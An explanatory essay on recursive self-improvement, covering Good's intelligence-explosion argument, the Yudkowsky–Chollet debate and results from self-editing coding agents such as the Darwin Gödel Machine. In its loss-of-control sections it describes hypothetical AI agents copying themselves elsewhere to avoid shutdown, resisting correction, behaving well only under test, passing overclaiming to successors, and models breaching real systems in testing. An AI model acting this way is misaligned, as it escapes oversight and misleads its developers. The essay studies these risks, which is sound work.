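# Could an AI system keep coding itself without people, or are complex systems too fragile for that?

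## What would it mean for an AI system to code itself without people?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, which then make the next round of improvements. The idea is about sixty years old and was speculative for most of that time. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, explains that this changed because AI systems can now program, do mathematics, use tools and work coherently for long stretches, and AI companies are starting to pursue the process deliberately. Some people expect it to end with machines that do all the inventing and that nobody can control. Others doubt it would get that far, because complex systems break and there would be nobody to repair this one.

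The two camps often mean different things by the same words. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement, such as a hammer used to forge a better hammer, to one that has fully automated its own improvement.

### The parts of an AI system

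A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is essentially a file of billions of numbers, called weights. These are set by a training run rather than written by programmers. During the run, a program shows the model an enormous quantity of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. This takes code, data and a great deal of computing power. Programmers can read and edit the code, but they can't usefully correct the weights line by line. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that developers also normally freeze the weights once a model goes into service. The model therefore doesn't learn from use unless someone adds a mechanism for it.

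By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. The harness is the ordinary program around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. With a harness that lets it read, write, run and test code, the model becomes a coding agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make a similar distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once without them.

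"An AI that rewrites its own code" could mean at least two things. An agent could edit its harness, which changes the agent but not its weights, where most of its ability lies. Or it could edit training code, which changes the model produced by the next training run, not the agent itself.

Before such agents existed, Yampolskiy (2015) pointed out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that if each generation replaces most of the source code, it is unclear what "self" refers to. Yampolskiy instead described the system as trying to create a different system that is better at the same goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) broadens the idea further. The loop can run through a whole research operation that includes agents, people, automated tests and computers, and no single program need ever rewrite itself. The process is recursive because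 the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next.

### Four cases

The simplest case is an agent that edits its harness. *Dalek* (2026) describes a system called STOP, in which an "improver" program uses a language model to raise another program's score on a task, then tries to improve its own code the same way. The model's weights don't change. With GPT-4, average performance rose from round to round, but with weaker models it fell. In a later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent edits its own code to produce new versions, tests each one on programming problems, and picks the next versions to modify from an archive of earlier ones.

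An agent can also edit the training code of a small model. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, a 630-line script that runs on a single graphics chip. As the blogger jacobbrooke95 (2026) describes it, the agent changes the training code, trains the small model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the model's error went down. It can repeat this all night unsupervised. The small model improves, but after five minutes of training on one chip it can't do the agent's job, so each round begins with the same agent and the improvement isn't yet recursive.

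In AI laboratories, agents carry out research under human direction. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged (cited in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). According to Der Spiegel (2026), people still decided which part of the code the AI should improve, and Anthropic's developers had to check the output line by line because too often it didn't work. Core contributors to *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for mathematics and search, rated how independently AI had worked on each part of the project, from 1 (help with single steps) to 5 (AI also picks the research objectives). Only one of the 99 ratings was a 5, and the levels the team assigned to whole tasks ranged from 2 to 4. The contributors were rating their own project, and ratings of independence reveal little about speed or quality. Still, the spread indicates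 that AI worked nearly alone on some tasks and needed close supervision on others.

In the last case, a system designs, trains and releases its successor with no person involved. There is no known example. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks one could appear within a year or two of May 2026, starting with a model well behind the best, because the best models cost far more and require the work of many people.

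A more sceptical essay, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), compares this goal to making self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry. Biologists have attempted that for seventy years and made real progress on the components. The comparison seems to me too pessimistic in one respect.

The comparison with chemists trying to build an organism makes the starting point for AI look worse than it is. AI companies already have a complete working process for making models, and they can hand over the steps people do one at a time. Chemists don't have an organism that already works with people carrying out some of its functions.

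### Where the cases sit on a ladder

Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems by what improves and by who or what checks the improvement. In the first group, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal is used to check changes, while people audit the results and decide what goes into use. In the third, the loop is closed, with no human review. Nearly all the work they surveyed falls in the second group, and it improves systems against a fixed outside standard. They reserve the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the standard.

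In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers proposed a second yardstick in a paper called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises its five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2 it finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. Level 3 adds decisions about what the model learns next, and Level 4 decisions about how it adapts once in service. At Level 5 the AI can redesign the improvement process itself. Neither group built its scheme around the four cases above, so the fit is rough:

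| Case | What improves | Who checks | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits its harness | The program around the model | Automatic tests, with people auditing | 1 to 3, or 5 if the edits change how later edits come about |
| Agent edits a small model's training code | A different, weaker model | An automatic score that people chose | 2 |
| Agents do a laboratory's research under direction | The laboratory's next model | People, often change by change | Mostly 1 and 2 |
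| System builds and releases its successor | The successor and the way of building it | No person | 5, without the human controls that Level 5 permits |

The levels on this ladder track who controls the process of improvement rather than how much improvement results, so a small harness experiment can rank at the top while a company whose agents write most of its code ranks near the bottom. The researchers put 5.9% of 491 existing papers, about 29, at Level 5, and none of those has set off runaway improvement. They account for this by distinguishing structural from effective recursion, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports. Recursion is structural when a change that one generation makes governs how a later generation improves. It is effective when the successors are also better on comparable budgets, as judged by an independent assessment. Whether such gains accumulate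 reliably over many generations remains an open empirical question.

At Level 5, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant the computing power and veto a release.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

AI research is fully automated when AI systems do all of it. Cunningham and colleagues define a slightly weaker condition, in which AI could make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might meet this condition and still employ people because of regulation or slowness to change. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as people or computing power. An intelligence explosion, on Cunningham and colleagues' strict definition, means that capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

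Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster and is applied to its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20%, the second by 3%, and after a few more the gains reach zero, because a faster optimiser of this kind finds nothing that the slower one missed. AI research could go the same way if ideas get harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them. It could also stall for lack of equipment. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting to use the chips.

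Acceleration doesn't guarantee an explosion either. Suppose capability doubles in 12 months, then in 11, then 10.5, then 10.25, with the doubling time approaching ten months but never falling below it. Progress speeds up forever, but capability is still finite at every date. If the doubling times are instead 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, they add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit inside two years. No physical system can follow that second curve to its end, but one might follow it for a while, which could be enough to matter.

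Acceleration is also possible without full automation, since the definition holds the number of people fixed but doesn't require it to be zero. A highly autonomous workflow may still add little to the loop if its products fail their tests or never reach the successor system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this in its model.

The companies' safety policies mix these ideas. The Rundown AI reports that Google DeepMind sets a threshold at fully automating a team that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI also names full automation, but one of its indicators is sustained improvement from one model generation to the next in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. A laboratory could meet that indicator by holding steady at five times the 2024 pace, without self-sustaining acceleration.

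### What "without people" rules out

If an AI system were strictly to code itself without people, people could not choose its goals, beyond giving it some initial instruction. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved inside a learning framework that people had designed. A laboratory's agents also work on problems that somebody picked, and Chen and colleagues describe the choice of research direction as the bottleneck that keeps people in the loop. Der Spiegel reports a test of whether an AI given only the instruction to develop a superintelligence could work out all the smaller tasks for itself.

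An AI system that codes itself without people also can't rely on people to judge the results. Every self-improvement loop needs a verifier, such as a test suite, a score, or a human reviewer, to determine whether a change is an improvement. Without people, something else has to do the reviewer's job. This is easiest in programming, where tests give quick results, and harder in fields where an experiment takes months. Even in programming, someone has to make sure that the tests measure the right thing.

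An AI system that codes itself would also have to make repairs, which are probably easier to forget. Training runs crash, disks fill up, and an agent that edits its own harness can delete the tool it edits with. An archive of old versions, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, can help the system recover from a bad edit, unless the machine that holds the archive fails.

Finally, an AI system that codes itself would still need hardware. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes the ambition as a system that draws only on computing resources, power and data. Somebody must supply all of these. The start-up Ricursive Intelligence has raised $300 million to have AI design the chips that later AI will run on, but making those chips still requires a factory with power, materials and maintenance.

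In the narrow sense, "without people" means that no person takes part in the research and engineering, though people still run the factories and power stations. In the wide sense, it means that no person takes part in anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adopts something close to the narrow sense, and asks anyone who talks of autonomous self-improvement to specify how much human involvement remains and where. The difference matters for any argument about fragility, because a system that couldn't keep a chip factory going for a week might still write its successor's training code.

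### The claim and the reply

The claim is that AI systems will design better AI systems than people can, and that their successors will do the same, until one is a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Machines would then take over inventing, as the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965. Many who accept this also fear a loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or replace the system.

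Critics reply that a system able to build AI has many interdependent parts, so a small failure can spread and bring down the rest. Machine-written code contains faults, and each generation would build on the faults of the one before. Without people to fix them, the process would break down long before it produced a superintelligence.

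## Why do some expect a superintelligent system to take over invention and escape control?

I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, made the argument in a few sentences of a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is a superintelligence in a slightly stronger sense, because it surpasses people at all intellectual work and not just nearly all. The passage, part of which Salvaggio quotes, comes down to five steps:

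1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People would therefore need to invent nothing after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

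Gizmodo points out that people who quote Good often leave out the proviso at the end. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The proviso matters because everything before it concerns ability, and a machine that is superb at designing machines could have any aims at all. Good's wording is also slightly circular, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself and so would have to trust it before they could check it. Good had seen the danger some years earlier, in the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, and thought that either utopia or the extermination of humanity might follow. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of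 serving people.

### A smaller starting point

Good's five steps start from a machine that already outdoes everybody at everything, and they give no reason to think that anyone will build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, starts from a much less capable system. In 1998 he coined the term "seed AI" for a system of modest ability that can rewrite its own source code. Each rewrite produces a slightly better programmer, which then does the next rewrite.

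Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, explains why a weak start might be enough by contrasting human designers with natural selection. Natural selection can't plan, so it produced general intelligence only after it had built up an enormous amount of other machinery. Designers can plan, so they can put crude versions of all the necessary parts together from the start. Once the whole has any intelligence, that intelligence can help build the rest. People have never been able to do this to themselves. They have improved their tools for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same.

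*Recursive self-improvement*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes a system that merely improves itself, and so makes steady gains, from one that also gets better at making improvements, so that each gain is larger than the last. The entry predicts that systems designed without self-improvement in mind, including neural networks, would have a harder time improving themselves.

The prediction has held up in one respect for today's language models, which are neural networks. Improving their weights takes another training run, which can last months and tie up many chips, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI would only have needed to edit its code and restart. People can notice a training run and refuse to pay for it.

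### From inventing to losing control

Good's argument and the seed both need further steps to end in a loss of control. The next step is usually that agents doing the research propose changes faster than people can review them, so people must either hold the agents back or approve work they haven't read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which has data up to May 2026, reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, now that Claude writes most of the code. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

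That employee could presumably have worked it out with enough time. The argument then supposes that some designs would be beyond people however long they had. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Somebody in 1517 who saw the plans for an air conditioner couldn't have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. They could still have switched one on and felt the cold. People can test a design they don't understand, at least for the effects they think to look for, but somebody in 1517 would have been less able to ask what happens when the refrigerant leaks.

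The last step is that an AI system could pass on its aims when it builds its successor, because it would choose the training data, write the examples of good behaviour and mark the successor's answers. If the older model is a little too ready to call a job finished, it will give high marks to answers that do the same, and the successor will learn to overclaim as well. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the older model trying to preserve its own traits.

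Anthropic includes this step among three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, progress stalls, and in the second, AI does most of the work while people keep setting the direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what their developers intended) could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic also thinks the models could be aligned enough to find solutions that people haven't found, or wise enough to halt development if they find none. The company says it is least certain about this part, and that people may be unable to build the tools needed to see which way things are going.

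When models build their successors, a fault can become more or less common with each generation. Suppose the first model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000. If each generation misbehaves one and a half times as often as the last, the rate after ten generations is about 58 in 10,000. If each generation instead halves the rate, it falls to about one in ten million. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, since no line of models that build each other exists. Much probably depends on what checks each new model. If the older model also supplies the tests, a fault in its judgement can hide a fault in its successor. Tests from outside that line have a better chance of catching it.

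Even a growing fault doesn't by itself put a system beyond control, because people could notice it and go back to an earlier model. They lose control only if the fault stays hidden until they can no longer correct it, perhaps because the system resists or runs on too many machines for anyone to find them all. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* describes a point of no return, after which people can't regain control. The argument for such a point depends on what the system can do in the world, and ability at AI research is only part of that.

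### Does a better designer always build a better designer?

Good's third step, that a machine could design better machines than people can, doesn't guarantee the explosion he infers from it. The gains can shrink from one round to the next, as they do when Yampolskiy's speed-up program works on its own code, so the machine's line of successors could run out of improvements after a few rounds.

Another problem with Good's first step is that it compares the machine with any one person, however clever. Building a frontier AI model takes a company, its suppliers and decades of published research, so a machine that beats every engineer individually might still fall short of what they do together. One reply is that software is easy to copy, so a company with one such machine can run thousands. Salvaggio considers whether thousands of copies add up to a research community.

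The economist Robin Hanson doubted an intelligence explosion on historical grounds. In *Fund UberTool?*, he imagines a company that asks investors to fund a set of tools, each of which helps to improve the others. The company plans to keep the improved tools to itself and pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson writes that such sets of tools exist, but their bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. No more than three in human history changed the growth rate of the world economy by much, so an investor should want strong evidence that this company had found another. Still, such bursts have happened before, and the tools in those cases could not do the designing themselves.

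Yudkowsky responds to arguments of this sort by asking what would happen if researchers thought a thousand times faster. They would still have to wait for experiments to run, so he guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still transform the field. Economists have since tried to work out when such a process speeds up and when it fades, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds runaway growth harder to get than recent models suggested.

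The argument also tends to depend on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, and that a machine with more of it does better at everything. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects that assumption and predicts that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. If that is right, a system could become far better than people at designing AI and remain worse at, say, judging whether a stranger is lying. This counts against Good's picture of a machine that outdoes people at everything, but it is less reassuring about control, because a system with odd weaknesses can still be very hard to stop.

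### Chollet: intelligence needs a world around it

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, published an essay called *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. His main objection was that people who expect an explosion treat intelligence as a "brain in jar" that someone could improve indefinitely while everything around it stayed the same. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. Most human ability is in books, tools and institutions rather than in people's heads. An intelligent AI would be one more part of that larger system, and speeding up one part of a factory line doesn't speed up the factory. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a similar distinction between an individual's cognitive capacity and the wider ability to solve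 problems with technology.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. Science has far more researchers and better tools than it had a century ago, but he judged that it has advanced at a roughly constant pace.

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's essay almost line by line. He argued that the differences between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, so the careers of clever people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. A human brain may suit human surroundings, he said, but people have also worked on the Moon. He also argued that Chollet had shown only that an AI system needs *some* experience of the world, not that it needs a lot or that getting it takes decades.

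The best example on Yudkowsky's side was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. In three days, without training on any human games, it surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations.

Go is an unusually favourable case, though. The rules never change, each game takes little computation, so a computer can play millions of them, and every game has a clear winner. An AI experiment may tie up thousands of chips for weeks and produce a result that people dispute. Yudkowsky may be right that there is no sharp line between Go and the problems people solve, but a difference of degree can still be large enough to determine how fast a process goes.

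Language models have complicated the dispute since then. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* notes that the most advanced models train on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. Chollet could fairly say this proves his point, because the models needed the accumulated culture. Yudkowsky could say they absorbed it during a training run, while a person takes twenty years to learn a small fraction of it.

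Neither Yudkowsky nor Chollet makes an especially strong case about the pace of progress. Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time despite every bottleneck, which refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. But this gives little support for an intelligence explosion, since an economy that doubles at regular intervals isn't exploding. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees that science has lately advanced at a steady pace, which he blames on human bureaucracies. Chollet's objection is therefore a reason to expect delays, but it doesn't establish the impossibility claimed in his essay's title.

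### Salvaggio: which "self" improves?

In November 2026, Salvaggio objected to the word "self" because, without people, the loop has to rely on automatic signals, and a signal that works for one task may be useless for another. A timer can reliably measure whether a program runs faster, but no instrument is nearly as good for deciding which research question deserves a year of work. On this view, the system improves only at tasks that happen to have good signals.

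Salvaggio also worries that a laboratory's agents are too alike, because they are many copies of one model with the same training. A loop needs variety to make progress, and without it the loop feeds back on itself like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker. As evidence, Salvaggio cites a study from summer 2026 in which agents tackled questions from research papers that were not yet public. The agents handled the engineering, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses and recognising that an approach had failed, and they didn't start again when they should have.

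The microphone analogy fits a model that trains on its own text better than it fits a laboratory. When agents run an experiment, the result comes from outside the model and can contradict what every copy expected. However, the agents in the study also ran experiments and paid too little attention to the results, which weakens this reply.

Anthropic argues that AI research seldom depends on flashes of insight. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are already good at that. Progress could therefore speed up even if people kept choosing the direction. Anthropic also thinks models may in time develop the judgement to choose it themselves, but its own evidence is mixed. When a researcher had made a good decision about what to try next, its models suggested something better only about a fifth of the time.

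### Control can go without an explosion

Even if Salvaggio is right and people go on choosing every research question, they could still lose control of AI, even in a year when its capabilities don't improve. For example, a company might have agents look after its servers, its accounts and the software that monitors the agents. The staff approve changes from summaries because nobody has time to read the code. When they want to switch the agents off, they discover that nobody can run the company without them, and that the agents have copied themselves elsewhere to keep the service going.

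The Future of Life Institute distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a gradual process in which AI systems surpass people at one ability after another. The gradual process gives people more time to react, but they have to use it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions several small warnings, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during testing. These breaches were not a full loss of control, and none required a model that could build its successor.

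People could also automate AI research fully and still be able to stop it. In another imaginary laboratory, AI does all the research, but people own the computers and decide how much computing power each project gets. They keep every new model off the network for months while a separate team examines it, and the team can refuse to release it. How safe this is depends on whether the team would catch a model that behaves well only during tests.

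In an essay for a university course, Arifette and Dabert argue that control depends more on how people design a system than on how intelligent it is. They compare Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that users quickly prompted to produce racist abuse, with ChatGPT, which is much more capable and better behaved. The comparison is fair evidence against the idea that a smarter system must be less obedient, but people designed both systems. Full automation removes the engineers who might have noticed something odd while working on something else, so any checks have to be built in deliberately.

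### Who believes it in 2026?

The argument used to come mainly from philosophers and a few computer scientists. The philosopher David Thorstad lists David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom among those who have defended it at length, along with the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell. AI companies now discuss it too. In TIME, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) reported a fear among people who build AI that progress would soon "accelerate violently". Two months later, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), also in TIME, described companies that warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it.

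Competition is one reason for this odd position. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify. It argues that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead.

AI companies differ on how much autonomy they want AI systems to have, according to Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher but says that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that any decision must depend on keeping human control. Elon Musk seems keener, and said in March that xAI's models might improve themselves without people by the end of 2026. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI favours systems that work within limits and without a high degree of autonomy.

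Outside the companies, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that building self-improving AI is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in November that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

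John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, takes a calmer view. He told the Associated Press that people have used each generation of models to write code for the next for years, and that attempts to have AI train better AI have brought minor improvements without big creative leaps. Experts at a July 2025 workshop didn't settle the matter. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect a rapid acceleration that leaves people less able to understand and control AI, while others see only "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

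## What have programs that rewrite their own code achieved?

In 1998 Yudkowsky's seed AI was only an idea. Researchers have since built several programs that rewrite parts of themselves, most of them in 2025 or later, and have published the scores of successive versions. When scores rise, the program may simply have become better at its tasks, or it may also have become better at improving itself. Good's argument that each round makes the next one easier depends on the second kind of gain.

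### Proving a change before making it

The strictest design came first and remains theoretical. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts with two parts, one that works on its task and one that searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms that describe the hardware, the computing resources each operation uses, what people know about the environment, the program's own code, and its utility, which is the number it tries to maximize. It looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making it now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the program makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

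"Leaving the code alone" includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the program can't make a change that brings a quick gain at the expense of a larger one. The same rule applies to its definition of utility, which it may change only if the change is an improvement by the old definition. In this design, a successor couldn't accidentally end up with different aims from its predecessor, though the original definition might still be a poor statement of what people wanted.

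Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, partly explains why nobody runs such a program. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "solves more problems than the current version". It shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. A self-improving program therefore can't have a general method for recognising improvements.

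The theorem still leaves room for proofs about particular programs, as Schmidhuber argues. He adds that it concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine also only has to show that making a change is better than not making it, without calculating the change's exact value. That could be easy if the change doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make.

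For a coding agent, the bigger obstacle is probably the axioms. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can write down a useful set of statements from which that behaviour follows. For example, a testing tool that helps an agent in one setup may confuse it in another, and there are no axioms from which to prove which will happen. Schmidhuber wrote that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. But engineers rarely prove that a change is good. They make it, run the program, and keep the change if it works.

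### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, turned this habit into an algorithm. They began with one coding agent whose harness was deliberately plain. It could run commands, and it could view or overwrite a whole file, but it had no tool for changing a few lines. The program then repeated five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only the original.
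2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the harness.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest children get another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The program discards the others.

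The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight is 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*). An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no working children and 0.1 with four. An agent that solves only 20% and has no working children has a weight of about 0.05, so the program will still try it now and then.

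Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. SWE-bench Verified contains real issues from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot set. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

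The changes would look familiar to programmers. The agent gained a way to view selected lines of a file and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best. But many edits damaged the agent, and only 51.3% of the modified versions in the SWE-bench experiment could still edit code.

Three comparison runs help separate the causes of the gain. The Polyglot scores here are from a smaller sample of tasks, so they differ from those above.

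| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the newest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps an archive, but always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the version where the original agent makes every edit, better agents never use their new abilities on the harness. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, against 30 for the full one. The 11-point difference is evidence that the agents had become better at improving themselves, but most of the gain didn't depend on that. The difference on Polyglot was 10 points, which is unlikely to be luck because three runs of the full version averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Running the full version on SWE-bench cost more than twice as much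 as either of the cheaper versions that Zhang and colleagues priced, which cost about $10,000 each.

The archive made an even larger difference. It lets the program return to an older agent after a bad edit instead of building on that edit, or keep developing a line of agents that looks poor at first. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored lower than its parent, but its descendants beat every earlier agent.

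The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 30 points is about as large as the difference that the choice of harness can make. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that scores on SWE-bench differ by as much as 29.8 points between harnesses using the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a poor harness and, without an engineer working on it, arrived at one comparable to the best open-source design that the benchmark's maintainers had checked. That is a real achievement, but the harness was still behind the best closed ones, so the result doesn't show that the system can go beyond what engineers can design.

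### Better parents and better evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents largely by their scores, on the assumption that an agent good at programming will also be good at reprogramming itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing the score used to choose an agent with the best result among its descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. An agent can therefore be good at fixing other people's code and still produce disappointing successors.

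Their program therefore pools the test results of each agent and all its descendants, which together form a family, and favors families with a high success rate. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 80, while agent B passes 9 of 20 and its descendants pass 50 of 80. A's own score is higher, at 60% against 45%, but the program favors B because B's family passes 59% of its tests and A's passes 32%. The family success rate correlated with the best later result at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, even when Wang and colleagues left out the branch that produced that result.

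They also proved that a program with perfect knowledge of each family's prospects could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, provided that proofs use no resources, tests are repeatable and only the final agent counts. The program they built only estimates those prospects, so it has no such guarantee.

Both the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine started at 40.0% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 task attempts each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computing was more impressive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to making edits and running tests in parallel. A longer run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine on all 500 tasks raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent solved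 40.1% of tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, about the same as the 39.6% solved by a leading human-designed agent running the same model.

It's harder to say that this program became better at improving itself. It selects families that produce good agents, and some of those agents may well be better at editing code. But people devised the selection rule, and the program can't edit it.

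*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but changed the information an agent uses to edit itself. Earlier programs based each edit on one failed attempt at a task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show an agent its attempts at two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose a task depends on ten features of the harness and one of them is broken. An agent that sees only this failure and guesses at random picks the broken feature one time in ten. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only three features with the first, the chance rises to one in three. An agent from another family that passes the first task also narrows the search, because something in its harness must work. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result in a mathematical model, assuming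 the comparisons are sound.

Their program raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, using 200 task attempts and a fairly small open-weight model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% from the same start. On SWE-bench, their program raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 73.3%. The comparisons between agents seem to matter most, since the Polyglot score fell to 74.6% without them and to 79.7% without the comparisons between tasks. The model's weights didn't change, so the original harness had left much of the model's ability unused.

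Those variants show that better evidence leads to better edits. It's unclear how much the later agents improved as editors because, unlike one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison runs, none of the variants keeps the original agent as the editor.

### Rewriting the part that does the rewriting

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failed attempt into a proposal for the next change, and the program can't change that step. This is tolerable for coding agents, because skill at coding should help at least somewhat with editing their own code. It would be a serious limit in other fields, such as poetry, where getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at changing its own code.

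In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into a single program that can rewrite both. They tried it on coding, reviewing research papers, designing reward signals for robots, and grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Although nobody had tailored the program to coding, its gains there were comparable to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

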